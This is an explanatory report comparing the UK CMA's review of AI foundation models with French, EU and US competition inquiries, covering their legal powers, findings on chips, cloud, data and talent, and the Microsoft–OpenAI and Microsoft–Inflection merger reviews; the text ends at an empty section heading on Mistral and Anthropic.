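# The UK CMA's review of AI foundation models compared with the French, EU and US competition inquiries

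## The four inquiries, their legal powers and their evidence

Between May 2023 and January 2025, four competition authorities studied generative AI, which produces text, images and other content on request. The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) started in May 2023. The European Commission, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the French Autorité de la concurrence followed between 9 January and 8 February 2024. ChatGPT had been public only since November 2022, but a handful of large technology companies already supplied the computing power and much of the money for the companies building such systems, and the authorities wanted to know how this would affect competition.

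Competition authorities enforce the laws against cartels, abuse of a dominant market position, and mergers that would leave customers with too little choice. Most can also study a whole industry without suspecting any company of an offence. They publish their findings and may later use them to pick cases or advise governments. All four inquiries were studies of this kind, and they ended in non-binding reports rather than fines or orders. The CMA and the FTC also enforce consumer protection law, which explains why the CMA looked at chatbots that mislead their users.

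### Foundation models and their supply chain

The CMA focused on foundation models, which are large AI models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. The other three authorities used the term "generative AI", which in practice meant much the same models and the products that run on them.

Developers build a foundation model in stages, according to the CMA's *AI Foundation Models: Initial report* (2023). In pre-training, they feed hundreds or thousands of gigabytes of data, commonly from public sources such as web pages, to a network with billions of parameters (the numbers that determine its output). Training adjusts the parameters until the network captures how words, or parts of images, tend to go together. Developers can then fine-tune the model on smaller, more selective datasets to make it behave as users expect, or to specialise it in a field such as law.

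The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes the industry as a stack, with chips at the bottom, then cloud computing, then data and models, and applications on top. Training requires huge numbers of parallel calculations, which general-purpose processors cannot do fast enough, so developers use graphics processing units (GPUs). Most come from Nvidia, which designs the chips and leaves the manufacturing to companies such as Taiwan's TSMC. Nvidia's programming software, CUDA, works only with Nvidia chips, and by Nvidia's estimate four million developers were using it in May 2023. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also design AI chips, but developers can only rent time on them through the designer's cloud service.

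Cloud providers rent out computing power, and the three largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A developer that does not want to rent must build its own data centre or get time on a public supercomputer. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models Update paper* (2024) confirmed that most developers rent. Training a model can take a lot of computing power. Meta used 2,048 Nvidia chips for 21 days to train the 65-billion-parameter version of its LLaMA model. Training costs also rose quickly. In 2023 the CMA cited an estimate of about $1.3 million for training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, put the cost of the models then in training at close to $1 billion.

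The key inputs for building a model are chips, computing capacity, data, skilled staff and capital. The developer may then publish the model's weights (the bulk of its trained parameters) for anyone to download, or keep them private and sell access through an interface, usually at a price per unit of text.

Most people encounter foundation models through applications such as chatbots, search engines that answer in prose and office software with a writing assistant. The CMA called the development and supply of models "upstream" and the markets where companies use them "downstream". Competition lawyers worry about the links between the two, because a company that controls something its rivals need at either level may refuse to supply it or may supply it on worse terms. Shutting rivals out in this way is called foreclosure. Companies that work at several levels have the most opportunity to do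 it. Google has its own chips, data centres, models and search engine. Microsoft had cloud services and office software in 2023 but relied heavily on OpenAI for models, through a partnership, meaning an investment or supply agreement that stops short of a purchase.

### Powers and evidence

The CMA opened its review on 4 May 2023, after a March 2023 government white paper asked British regulators to help AI develop responsibly. The launch document, *AI Foundation Models: Initial review* (2023), named three themes: competition in the development of models, the effect of models on other markets, and consumer protection. The CMA left copyright, data protection, jobs and any detailed assessment of the chip industry to other bodies. It invited submissions until 2 June and also planned to use published research, meetings and "short information requests" to AI labs, suppliers, customers and investors.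 By its initial report on 18 September, it had engaged with over 70 stakeholders, including model developers, businesses that use the models, consumer organisations and academics.

The CMA chose a form of inquiry in which it could not compel anyone to give evidence. Under section 174 of the Enterprise Act 2002, it can demand documents, data and testimony for its general market work only after publishing a market study notice. The timetable on the case page, the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023), lists no such notice. Later guidance from the CMA (2026) draws the same distinction: a market review relies on voluntary evidence, while a market study brings compulsory powers and a 12-month limit. A market investigation is slower still and allows the CMA to impose remedies by order. The review was quick, taking four and a half months from launch to report.

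The CMA used a second round of evidence for its short update paper of 11 April 2024 and its longer *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* of 16 April. It met over 30 stakeholders, held a workshop for 45 people from universities and civil society, spoke to developers and others in the United States, and finished with about 20 further conversations in 2024. These groups may overlap, so the figures cannot be added to give a total. By then the CMA had also begun to ask about AI chips.

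The European Commission, which enforces competition law across the EU, published its call for contributions on 9 January 2024 and closed it on 11 March. The call covered virtual worlds as well as generative AI, and about 120 contributions concerned generative AI. Contributions were voluntary and open to anyone. The Commission did not open a sector inquiry, the formal procedure for examining a whole industry under Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main law on competition procedure, but it did send information requests to several large digital companies. Under the same regulation, a company may decline a simple request, though it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. It must answer a request that the Commission makes by formal decision. On 19 September 2024, Commission staff reported on the consultation in a policy brief, with a disclaimer that the views were the authors' own.

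The FTC, by contrast, questioned only five companies, all under compulsion. In January 2024 it sent orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI under section 6(b) of the FTC Act. This section allows it to require written answers from a company about its business, conduct and relations with other companies, without accusing it of breaking the law. The orders concerned three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The FTC chose these partnerships because press reports showed them to be the largest.

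Each company had to supply the agreements themselves and documents on the strategy behind them. The FTC also asked about the agreements' practical consequences, such as who had a say in product releases, and about the companies' analyses of competition in their markets and for AI inputs. It also requested anything the companies had given to other government bodies, including foreign ones, in similar inquiries. The companies submitted answers until September 2024. Staff of the FTC's Office of Technology published their report on 17 January 2025, with a note on the cover that the views were theirs and not necessarily those of the FTC or any commissioner.

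The Autorité de la concurrence opened its inquiry on its own initiative on 8 February 2024. Article L. 462-4 of the French Commercial Code allows it to give an opinion on any competition question without a complaint or a request from the government. Its public consultation ran until 22 March, and replies were voluntary. About 40 parties and 10 associations gave their views. The inquiry led to Opinion 24-A-05 of 28 June 2024, a sector opinion, which is a non-binding report on how competition works in an industry. The opinion gives the views of the Autorité as an institution, just as the CMA's reports give the CMA's views, while the policy brief and the FTC report give only the views of the staff who wrote them.

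| Inquiry | Legal power | Duty to answer | Evidence | Main texts | Whose view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA, from 4 May 2023 | General review function; no market study notice | None | Over 70 stakeholders for the first report; further meetings and a workshop for the 2024 texts | Initial report, 18 September 2023; update paper and technical report, 11 and 16 April 2024 | The CMA's |
| European Commission, from 9 January 2024 | Call for contributions, plus information requests to companies | None for the call; for the requests, only if made by formal decision | About 120 contributions on generative AI; replies to the requests | Policy brief, 19 September 2024 | The staff authors' |
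| FTC, from January 2024 | Section 6(b) of the FTC Act | Yes | Contracts, internal documents and answers from five companies; public sources | Staff report, 17 January 2025 | The staff authors' |
| Autorité de la concurrence, from 8 February 2024 | Own-initiative opinion, Article L. 462-4 of the Commercial Code | None for the consultation | About 40 parties and 10 associations | Opinion 24-A-05, 28 June 2024 | The Autorité's |

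### How the design limits the conclusions

The FTC's orders gave its staff confidential contracts and related internal papers, which a voluntary inquiry could not compel companies to hand over. The CMA counted over 90 partnerships involving the largest technology companies and Nvidia, but it followed the sector through public information and conversations with stakeholders. In 2023 it conceded that the actual costs of training a model were "relatively unknown unless publicly released", and it used estimates from Stanford University's AI Index instead. FTC staff could quote a cloud provider's own document, in which the company explained that computing resources had become the main limit on the quality of results across many AI tasks.

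But the FTC left much of what it collected unpublished. US law protects companies' trade secrets and confidential financial information, so staff aggregated or anonymised it where necessary. A reader cannot tell which of the three cloud providers wrote the document about computing resources. Even the sums invested in each partnership come from press reports and the companies' public statements. The companies stopped supplying information two months before Amazon announced another $4 billion for Anthropic in November 2024, so FTC staff cited the public announcement.

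The larger limit is that the FTC sent no orders to rival developers, customers or chip makers. Its staff could establish what the contracts permitted but had much less evidence of how they affected anyone outside them, so they wrote of "areas to watch" and of what the partnerships "could" do. They cautioned against extending their analysis to other partnerships and stated that the report was "not a formal legal or economic analysis". The report neither found that the three partnerships harmed competition nor cleared them.

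The British, French and EU inquiries covered the whole sector, so they could compare a small developer's position with a cloud provider's, or look at companies with no large partner. But they relied more on submissions than the US inquiry did, and people who make submissions choose what to disclose. A company with an awkward exclusivity clause has less reason to write in than a developer that is short of chips, particularly as the CMA had warned that it might use submissions in its enforcement work or share them with other regulators. Counts of 70 stakeholders or 120 contributions do not show how well they represented the industry. The CMA did not plan to publish summaries of the evidence on its website, so when it attributes a point to "stakeholders", an outsider often cannot tell whether it came from a cloud provider or one of the provider's customers. The Commission's information requests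 may have filled some of the gaps in its evidence, but the policy brief remains a staff paper.

Neither the CMA nor the FTC defined a market in the legal sense, which is normally an early step towards proving that a company is dominant. Both explained in a footnote that they used the word "market" in its everyday meaning. In April 2024 the CMA officially warned that a few established technology firms "could profoundly shape" the markets around foundation models. To act against any of those firms, it would still have had to open a case and gather evidence to the standard that the case required.

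## What they found about the AI supply chain and what they recommended

The CMA, the Autorité and the Commission described much the same supply chain, in which developers struggled to get chips, computing capacity, good data and experienced staff, and the largest technology companies had easier access to all of them. The authorities disagreed more about how serious each shortage was. The Autorité and the Commission's staff linked many of the shortages to conduct that could break competition law, while the CMA's 2023 report mostly left such questions open. The FTC asked only about three partnerships, so it reported less on the supply chain.

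### Chips

In September 2023 the CMA reported a shortage of AI chips. Nvidia led the market, the high fixed costs of manufacturing favoured established producers, and other chip designers had reportedly struggled to compete. In April 2024 developers were still complaining of delays, but Intel, AMD, Amazon, Google and Microsoft had released or announced their own chips, and the CMA concluded that the market was diversifying.

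*Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds*, the Commission's policy brief (Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori, 2024), reported that buyers waited nearly 12 months at the end of 2023 for Nvidia's H100, the chip that developers then used most. The wait later fell to three or four months. The staff took these figures from the trade press, which had reported the shorter wait as early as February 2024. Each chip still cost a reported $30,000 to $40,000. A small developer could not afford to buy its own, since 2,000 of them would cost $60 million to $80 million.

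The French Autorité de la concurrence's summary of its opinion, *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024), lists ways in which chip suppliers might break the law: price fixing, limits on production, unfair contract terms and discrimination between customers. The authority was also concerned about the industry's dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software and about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies that specialise in AI, such as CoreWeave. The opinion presented these as risks and did not find that any supplier had broken the law. The authority's investigators had already carried out an unannounced inspection in the graphics card sector in September 2023.

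FTC staff had an internal company document about a few large customers hoarding scarce chips. If the document was accurate, the shortage affected small customers more than the average waiting time would suggest. However, the document shows only one company's view of the market, not how many chips anyone held.

### Computing capacity

According to the CMA, a developer without its own data centre could get capacity from a cloud provider in three ways. It could pay the on-demand rate, which was expensive and did not guarantee that chips would be available. It could commit to one or three years at a discount, but might then wait six to nine months. Or it could become the provider's partner, which brought lower prices and higher priority. Only a few developers had managed this, and some people in the industry called such a partnership "critically important". Others complained that providers favoured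 customers they already knew. In 2023 none of the three largest providers offered Nvidia's A100 chips in the UK, which was a problem for British developers whose data could not leave the country.

The Autorité de la concurrence was more concerned about what happened after a developer chose a provider. Cloud companies were giving AI start-ups particularly large credits for free computing time and making it technically difficult to switch providers. A start-up that builds its systems around one provider while the credits last may find it too expensive to leave when they run out. The authority had described these practices in a 2023 opinion on cloud services, and they now seemed to be intensifying. Kowalski and colleagues reported similar obstacles to switching, including discounts for committed spending and restrictive software licences.

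Public supercomputers offered a partial alternative. The AI company Hugging Face used a French one, Jean Zay, to develop its BLOOM model. The Autorité wanted more of this, but the CMA doubted that it could support a commercial business, because each project needed a research grant.

Developers also need computing power after training, since every answer a model gives uses some. Unlike many digital services, a chatbot therefore cannot add users at almost no cost. The Commission's staff thought the cost of running a model, on top of the cost of training it, strongly favoured large companies.

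### Data

Developers had trained several well-known models, including GPT-3 and LLaMA, entirely on data that was free to use. In April 2024 the CMA still knew of no single source that developers regarded as indispensable. But it saw how data could become a barrier. Research cited in its 2023 report suggested that developers might use up the high-quality text on the public web within three years. Owners of search engines had an advantage even with public data, because websites that block other crawlers usually allow those of search engines. One stakeholder estimated that cleaning ordinary web data to the standard of a search index would cost tens of millions of dollars.

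The authorities took different views of data that developers have to pay for. In 2023 the CMA was not sure that large companies would have an advantage in buying it, since several start-ups had raised a lot of money. A year later Kowalski and colleagues called licence fees a significant barrier, especially for start-ups without a large platform behind them. The Autorité de la concurrence cited Google's agreement to pay Reddit $60 million a year, and warned that exclusive or very expensive deals could be anti-competitive. Timing explains part of the difference, because Google made its deal with Reddit after the CMA's first report, and by April 2024 the CMA was hearing similar complaints.

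Developers hoped to get around the problem with synthetic data, generated by simulations or other AI models. The CMA's first report cited two studies in which models trained on such data got worse. Seven months later, the CMA noted that Microsoft, Anthropic and Google had all used synthetic data in models they had released. The Commission's staff reported a general view that synthetic data could not fully replace real data.

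Only the Autorité had already fined a company in a case involving training data. In March 2024 it fined Google €250 million for breaking commitments to press publishers. It found, among other things, that Google had trained the model behind its Bard chatbot on the publishers' content without telling them or giving them an effective way to refuse. The opinion suggested that competition law could treat such use as an exploitative abuse, in which a dominant company imposes unfair terms on those it deals with.

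### Skilled staff and capital

Engineers learn much of their trade by working on large models, which few companies can afford to train. The shortage of computing capacity therefore makes the shortage of staff worse. One stakeholder told the CMA that the best engineers choose employers based on their resources. OpenAI reportedly offered Google's researchers pay packages worth up to $10 million.

The CMA heard no concerns about non-compete clauses in 2023, and the Commission's consultation did not find them to be widespread. The Autorité de la concurrence warned employers against fixing wages or agreeing not to hire each other's staff. It also saw a risk in companies hiring whole teams, as did Kowalski and colleagues. In an acqui-hire, a company hires most of another's key staff instead of buying the business, and often takes a licence to its technology. Microsoft had done this with the start-up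 Inflection. A large company could use such a deal to remove a competitor.

The French and UK authorities interpreted the investment boom differently. AI companies raised over $22 billion in 2023, up from about $4 billion in 2022, and the Autorité saw the need for repeated investment on this scale as a barrier to entry. The CMA's first report emphasised that small developers were finding investors. For example, the French start-up Mistral had raised $113 million when it was four weeks old.

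### Distribution and the Gemini Nano question

A developer with a good model still needs a way to reach customers, and the largest technology companies already had one. Microsoft had added its Copilot assistant to Windows, Office and the Bing search engine, and Google had added its Gemini models to its office software. The CMA accepted that customers could benefit, but feared that these companies would make it harder to choose a rival's model. It also noted that cloud providers had opened marketplaces, such as Amazon's Bedrock, where businesses could buy access to models from several developers. The marketplaces were still new, but their owners might eventually control which models reached customers.

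According to Kowalski and colleagues, the Commission was looking into Google's agreements with phone makers such as Samsung to pre-install Gemini Nano, a Google model small enough to run on a phone. It was examining whether these agreements made it harder for other models to get onto the same phones.

Suppose a phone comes with Google's model installed. If Google's agreement with the phone maker is exclusive, or the phone maker sees no reason to include a second model, a rival can only reach the customer later, for example through an app. Many people keep using what came with the device, so the rival has fewer users and less revenue to spend on its next model. It may eventually give up even if its model was better, which would be foreclosure. Control of chips or cloud capacity can have the same effect earlier, by stopping the rival from building a competitive model.

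Pre-installation does not automatically lead to any of this, because customers might switch easily or the phone maker might offer several models. A model on the phone can also answer faster than one in a data centre, and it keeps personal data on the device. The policy brief contained no finding against Google.

The CMA asked whether a company had both the ability and the incentive to shut out rivals. Incentive is often harder to prove. A cloud provider that turns away a developer loses a paying customer, so it has an incentive to do this only if it expects to gain more elsewhere. The CMA thought the largest companies might well expect this, because AI threatened their existing products, such as search engines and office software.

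### Open models, small models and user feedback

The authorities were less certain whether three developments would weaken or reinforce the largest companies' advantages. One was the spread of open models, whose weights anyone can download. A start-up that uses one avoids most of the cost of pre-training. Researchers had fine-tuned LLaMA to make the chatbots Vicuna, Alpaca and Koala for $100 to $600 each. Vicuna's developers claimed it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, although the CMA pointed out that there was no generally accepted test for this.

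In 2023 stakeholders told the CMA that open models were usually smaller and weaker than the best closed ones. The CMA did not predict whether this gap would last, and it was unsure whether companies would keep releasing open models. Many of the most capable open models came from large or well-funded companies, and Mistral had already put its newest models under paid licences. The Autorité de la concurrence said that the terms of an open model's licence could also lock users in.

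Small models also raised hopes of more competition. Developers had mostly improved their models by making them larger and training them on more data, which favoured companies with money. Microsoft then reported that its Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, outperformed a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on some tests of coding and reasoning. Kowalski and colleagues thought that efficient models could transform the industry if the trend continued. But the CMA noted that the largest models were still growing. Models that fit on a phone also raise the problem of pre-installation again.

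The authorities disagreed most about user feedback. If a popular chatbot improves as people use it, and so attracts more users, its rivals may never catch up. The Autorité counted this among large companies' existing advantages. The CMA found the evidence mixed. Developers had to review feedback by hand before training on it, which limited how much they could use, and one said it could not retrain its model on feedback at all. Yet a company with many users said more feedback had not become less valuable. The Commission's staff were also uncertain, though they thought a model could learn from users' corrections and uploaded files.

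### Principles, risks and recommendations

The CMA responded in 2023 with seven principles for companies to follow voluntarily. It said developers should have ready access to key inputs, and the market should sustain a range of business models, both open and closed. Businesses should have enough choice in how they use models and the flexibility to switch or combine them. Fair dealing meant no anti-competitive bundling, tying (making customers take one product to get another) or self-preferencing (favouring one's own products over rivals'). Transparency meant telling users about a model's risks and limitations, and accountability meant that developers and deployers were answerable for its output.

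In April 2024 the CMA reduced its list of principles to six by merging flexibility into choice, because both were about customers' freedom to choose. It also broadened the diversity principle and tied accountability more closely to transparency. It said developers should give the businesses that deploy their models enough information to assess them, and those businesses should inform their users.

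The larger change was in the CMA's assessment of the market. Its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said it now had ["real concerns"](CMA), and the CMA set out three linked risks: companies that control key inputs might restrict access to them, powerful companies might use their existing products to limit customers' choice of models, and partnerships might strengthen the same companies' positions across the supply chain. The CMA warned that some markets could end up with only one or a few providers.

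Developers had released over 120 models in about six months, and *Oops AI did it again*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, objected that so much new entry suggested competition was working very well. But the number of new models doesn't show whether new companies could keep competing without a large partner, which was the CMA's concern.

Kowalski and colleagues listed five risks, two of which closely match the CMA's concerns about inputs and customer choice. Another was agreements between direct competitors, which might weaken competition or allow them to share sensitive information. The remaining two were margin squeeze, where a company charges rivals so much for an input, or prices its own final product so low, that the rivals cannot make a profit, and the risk that a large company might buy a young competitor to eliminate it. The staff discussed partnerships separately from these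 five risks and said that they might need scrutiny. Unlike the CMA's principles, the five risks correspond to types of case that the Commission can already bring, and the staff cited its past decisions against Google as likely models.

The Autorité de la concurrence made the most specific recommendations, none of which needed new legislation. It asked the European Commission to consider using the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which places special obligations on large platforms known as gatekeepers. Designating companies as gatekeepers for cloud services that sell access to AI models would ban some of the practices in advance. The Autorité also asked the French consumer and competition directorate to monitor cloud credits for AI companies. It wanted better access to computing power, a balance between paying rights holders and giving developers data, and more transparency about large companies'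 investments.

The Commission's staff said that the DMA already covered AI features built into a gatekeeper's regulated services and might later cover other AI services, but they did not commit to a new designation. FTC staff identified three areas to watch: access to computing power and engineers, the cost to developers of switching cloud providers, and the sensitive information that cloud providers received from their partners.

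## How they examined partnerships between technology companies and AI developers

### What the FTC found in the contracts

FTC staff could use the contracts and internal documents to explain what each side gained from Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and from Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The table lists the publicly reported sums.

| Partnership | Reported investment | Developer's reported commitment to buy cloud services |
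|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment linked to Amazon's second $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

All three cloud providers stood to profit if their partners did. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft had a right to part of OpenAI's profits, up to a reported $92 billion. According to press reports, the providers also took a share of revenue, including revenue from models that the developers sold directly. In internal documents, some of the companies discussed the possibility of a provider eventually buying its partner, though others were less keen on the idea.

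The providers' influence over developers' decisions varied. In at least one partnership the provider's senior executives could advise the developer, and in at least one the provider got advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board for part of 2024, and one person had earlier sat on both companies' boards for over three years. FTC staff did not say which providers had consultation rights, but the CMA named Amazon as one in a merger decision, *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*. Amazon could advise Anthropic on significant business issues, and Anthropic had to tell Amazon about any potential change of control so that Amazon could make a counteroffer.

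Some terms restricted how a developer could sell its models. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model itself before launching it on the provider's cloud, or attract customers to its own service by offering a substantially better model only there.

The providers were all building their own models, and the partnerships let them see closely how a leading developer worked. Several could use their partner's models, source code or training methods. One described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive, and at least one planned to train its models on its partner's output. In at least one partnership, each company placed engineers in the other's teams. At least one provider saw its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue, and one wrote that its partnership was a "multi-year crystal ball" for planning data centres.

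In return, the developers got discounted computing power, technical help and a way to reach the providers' business customers. Some discounts were much larger than the advertised ones, and Google already advertised about 56% off some GPU services for customers who committed to three years. FTC staff had not asked what terms other large customers had negotiated, so they could not tell whether those terms were equally good.

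### Circular spending

FTC staff used the term "circular spending" for an arrangement in which a cloud provider invests in a developer and the developer commits to spend much of the money on the provider's services. The clearest example is Amazon's first investment in Anthropic, which totaled $4 billion, with $1.25 billion paid in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024. Anthropic reportedly agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years.

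The stake still costs Amazon money, because it has to pay for the chips, buildings and electricity. If supplying a dollar's worth of computing costs Amazon 60 cents (an invented figure), then over five years it pays $4 billion for the stake and $2.4 billion to provide the service, and receives $4 billion in cloud revenue. Its net spending is $2.4 billion for a stake nominally priced at $4 billion. It also has a guaranteed customer for its data centres.

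The internal documents suggested that investments and cloud contracts were linked, although at least one provider said publicly that its own were separate deals negotiated by different teams. One provider listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another noted that it took little risk in building capacity for its partner, because it could resell the capacity or use it internally if the partner ran out of money.

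Circular spending is not necessarily harmful. Anthropic needed billions of dollars' worth of computing regardless of who invested in it. Rival cloud providers lose out only if Anthropic would otherwise have bought more from them, and the contracts alone cannot show that. The term "circular spending" also describes Google's partnership less well, because Anthropic reportedly committed to spend more than Google reportedly invested.

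### The three concerns and Ferguson's objection

The first of the FTC staff's three concerns was access to inputs. A cloud provider that owns part of a developer has a reason to give that developer scarce chips before others. In 2023 one provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods and could not commit to long contracts. Staff did not know whether this had improved. Rival cloud providers might also suffer if contracts kept some of the industry's largest customers from using them. Staff also asked whether the partnerships would leave a few companies with most of the scarce engineering talent.

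Staff also worried that developers would find it hard to leave their providers. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's Azure cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later. Anthropic was starting to use Amazon's own Trainium chips, so leaving Amazon would also mean changing chips and rewriting the software that interacts directly with them.

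The remaining concern was that providers might use their partners' confidential information to compete against those partners. One company's document mentioned the risk of a provider "cloning" its partner's research. The problem extends beyond the partnerships, because each provider can see how much its marketplace customers use other developers' models. Microsoft's marketplace had nearly 1,700 models in May 2024.

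Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publishing the report but objected to the chapter containing these concerns. He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry, or even about the partnerships themselves. He told readers to skip the chapter or read it "with tremendous skepticism". Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, who joined his dissent, wrote in her *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) that the report still described the partnerships in more detail than had previously been public.

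Ferguson's objection is strongest on access to inputs, because the FTC had not questioned the developers that might have been left short of chips. It is weaker on switching costs and confidential information, because the contracts and internal documents show directly what a developer had promised to buy and what its provider could see, though not whether the provider misused that information. In a blog post published with the report, FTC staff listed as an open question how providers share information between their AI, investment and cloud teams.

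### Partnerships across the sector

The CMA's map of over 90 partnerships showed the same few technology companies investing in or supplying one developer after another. *UK Regulator Deems Microsoft and Inflection AI's Partnership a Merger* (Jackson, 2024) quotes a description of this pattern as an "interconnected web". An authority that examines one small investment at a time could easily miss it. But such a map represents a minor distribution agreement and a $10 billion investment in the same way, and it cannot show which links give one company power over another.

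The Autorité de la concurrence concentrated on minority shareholdings, where a large company buys part of a developer without gaining control. Such a stake may give the two companies less reason to compete, or tie the developer to its investor as a customer, yet it usually falls outside EU and French merger law. The Digital Markets Act already requires gatekeepers to tell the European Commission about planned acquisitions, and the Autorité proposed that the Commission use the same form to ask about a gatekeeper's minority stakes in the target's sector. It did not ask for a ban or a new duty to notify every stake.

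Kowalski and colleagues gave the fullest case for partnerships. They argued that a small developer can get computing power it could not otherwise afford and reach customers through its partner's products. Two companies with different skills may make something neither could alone, and their expertise may spread to the rest of the market. When an input is scarce, working together may also reduce costs or increase supply. Kowalski and colleagues concluded that partnerships can help competition when they do not grant exclusive rights.

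By that standard, Anthropic's position looked better than OpenAI's. Anthropic bought computing power from both Amazon and Google, and the CMA described both supply arrangements as non-exclusive. OpenAI depended on Microsoft alone until early 2025. However, a non-exclusive contract can tie a developer to its provider if it includes a large enough spending commitment.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

The authorities could stop or change a partnership under merger law only if it gave the investor enough control. UK law has three levels of control. The lowest is material influence, where an investor can influence a company's policy but not decide it. The next is de facto control, where the investor can decide the policy in practice, and the highest is a controlling interest. The CMA can review a deal that gives an investor any of these levels of control, or moves it to a higher one, if the target's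 UK turnover or the companies' combined share of supply is large enough. EU law has no equivalent of material influence. The Commission can review only a concentration, which requires a lasting change of control.

The CMA began looking at Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him four days later. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him. The CMA suspected that Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI, which might allow it to withhold OpenAI's models from rivals in cloud services and office software. Unlike the foundation models review, the merger inquiry gave the CMA the power to demand internal documents.

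The CMA announced its decision on 5 March 2025 and later published the full text, *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Microsoft admitted that it had had material influence over OpenAI since its first investment in 2019, but it was too late for the CMA to review that investment. In 2019 the CMA's merger staff had not considered the deal worth investigating, because OpenAI was not yet selling anything in the UK. When Microsoft told them about its $10 billion investment in 2023, they decided that Microsoft's level of influence had probably not changed. The only remaining question was whether that influence had since become de facto control.

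The CMA examined Microsoft's role as an investor, as a supplier of computing power and as a licensee of OpenAI's technology. Microsoft had few formal voting rights, could not appoint a director and had less than an hour's notice of Altman's dismissal. The CMA concluded that Microsoft's support might have been essential to his return, but that OpenAI's executives and staff had also forced the board to act.

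The evidence on computing power was less favourable to Microsoft. As OpenAI's exclusive supplier, Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI, and the CMA found that its control over supply had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and work with other companies. In January 2025, while the inquiry was still open, the two companies changed their agreement. Microsoft kept the exclusive right to host OpenAI's programming interface, through which other businesses use OpenAI's models. For other new capacity, Microsoft got a right of first refusal, and OpenAI could go elsewhere if Microsoft did not meet its needs. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build additional capacity, which enabled Stargate, a data centre project with a planned initial investment of $100 billion.

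OpenAI had found new investors and made a deal with Apple. The CMA decided that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it, so the CMA could not review the partnership. It explicitly did not rule out competition concerns. Because the CMA relied particularly on recent changes, its decision does not settle whether Microsoft had control under the earlier terms.

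Critics argued that government pressure on regulators to support economic growth may have influenced the outcome, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. They had little direct evidence for this. The CMA issued its decision only a day after formally launching the inquiry, but it had first asked for comments 15 months earlier, according to its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). However, the CMA's published reasons are hard to check because it removed many of the examples of Microsoft's influence for commercial confidentiality.

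Kowalski and colleagues reported in September 2024 that the Commission's preliminary view was that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI, even after Altman returned and Microsoft joined the board as an observer, but they gave no detailed reasons. The Commission reached this view before the January 2025 changes, so it cannot have depended on them. Neither authority went beyond the question of control, but the CMA, unlike the Commission, could have reviewed the partnership on the basis of material influence if it had acted in time.

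### Microsoft and Inflection

In March 2024, Microsoft hired almost all of the team at Inflection, including two of the founders, and acquired a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Inflection had made the chatbot Pi and the model behind it. The CMA first had to decide whether such a deal was a merger.

In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, the CMA decided that UK merger law applied. The law applies when two "enterprises" come under common control, and an enterprise can be just part of a company's activities. AI models soon become outdated without further work, so the CMA considered the development team the core of the business. With the team and the licence from Inflection, Microsoft could continue Inflection's plans for consumer products. The CMA added that a team with the right know-how might count as an enterprise even without other assets.

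Microsoft's deal with Inflection also had to meet the share of supply test, which requires the companies to together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. The CMA measured shares by visits to chatbot websites in February 2024, and counted ChatGPT towards Microsoft's share because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. The combined share was above 25%. Inflection contributed less than five percentage points of it, which was enough because the test requires only some increase.

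The CMA then cleared the deal on 4 September 2024. Few people in the UK used Inflection's chatbot, Pi, and the company had not achieved lasting growth in users. It had tried to make Pi more emotionally intelligent than other chatbots, but rivals did not see this as a serious threat and could have copied it. Its business selling models to companies had barely begun. The CMA therefore concluded that the deal would do little to reduce competition.

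The European Commission also considered the deal a merger, or "concentration". According to Kowalski and colleagues, this was because Microsoft had acquired everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in foundation models and chatbots, while what remained of Inflection was turning to other work. But the deal did not meet the EU's turnover thresholds, so the Commission needed national authorities to refer it.

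Seven EU countries had asked the European Commission to review Microsoft's hiring of staff from the AI developer Inflection. The Dutch competition authority, the ACM, was worried that Microsoft had eliminated an innovative new competitor. On 3 September 2024, in a case about Illumina's purchase of the cancer-testing company Grail, the European Court of Justice ruled that a national authority could refer a deal below the EU's merger thresholds only if it had the power to review the deal itself. The ACM lacked that power and withdrew its request. The other six countries also withdrew theirs, and the Commission dropped the matter, according to Reuters' *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024).

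The two authorities agreed that hiring a team could amount to a merger, but they reached different outcomes because they had different rules on which mergers they could review. The CMA's findings suggest that the Commission might also have cleared the deal. But the CMA studied Pi's position among UK users, and no authority tested the Dutch concerns against evidence from the EU.

### Mistral, Anthropic and later changes

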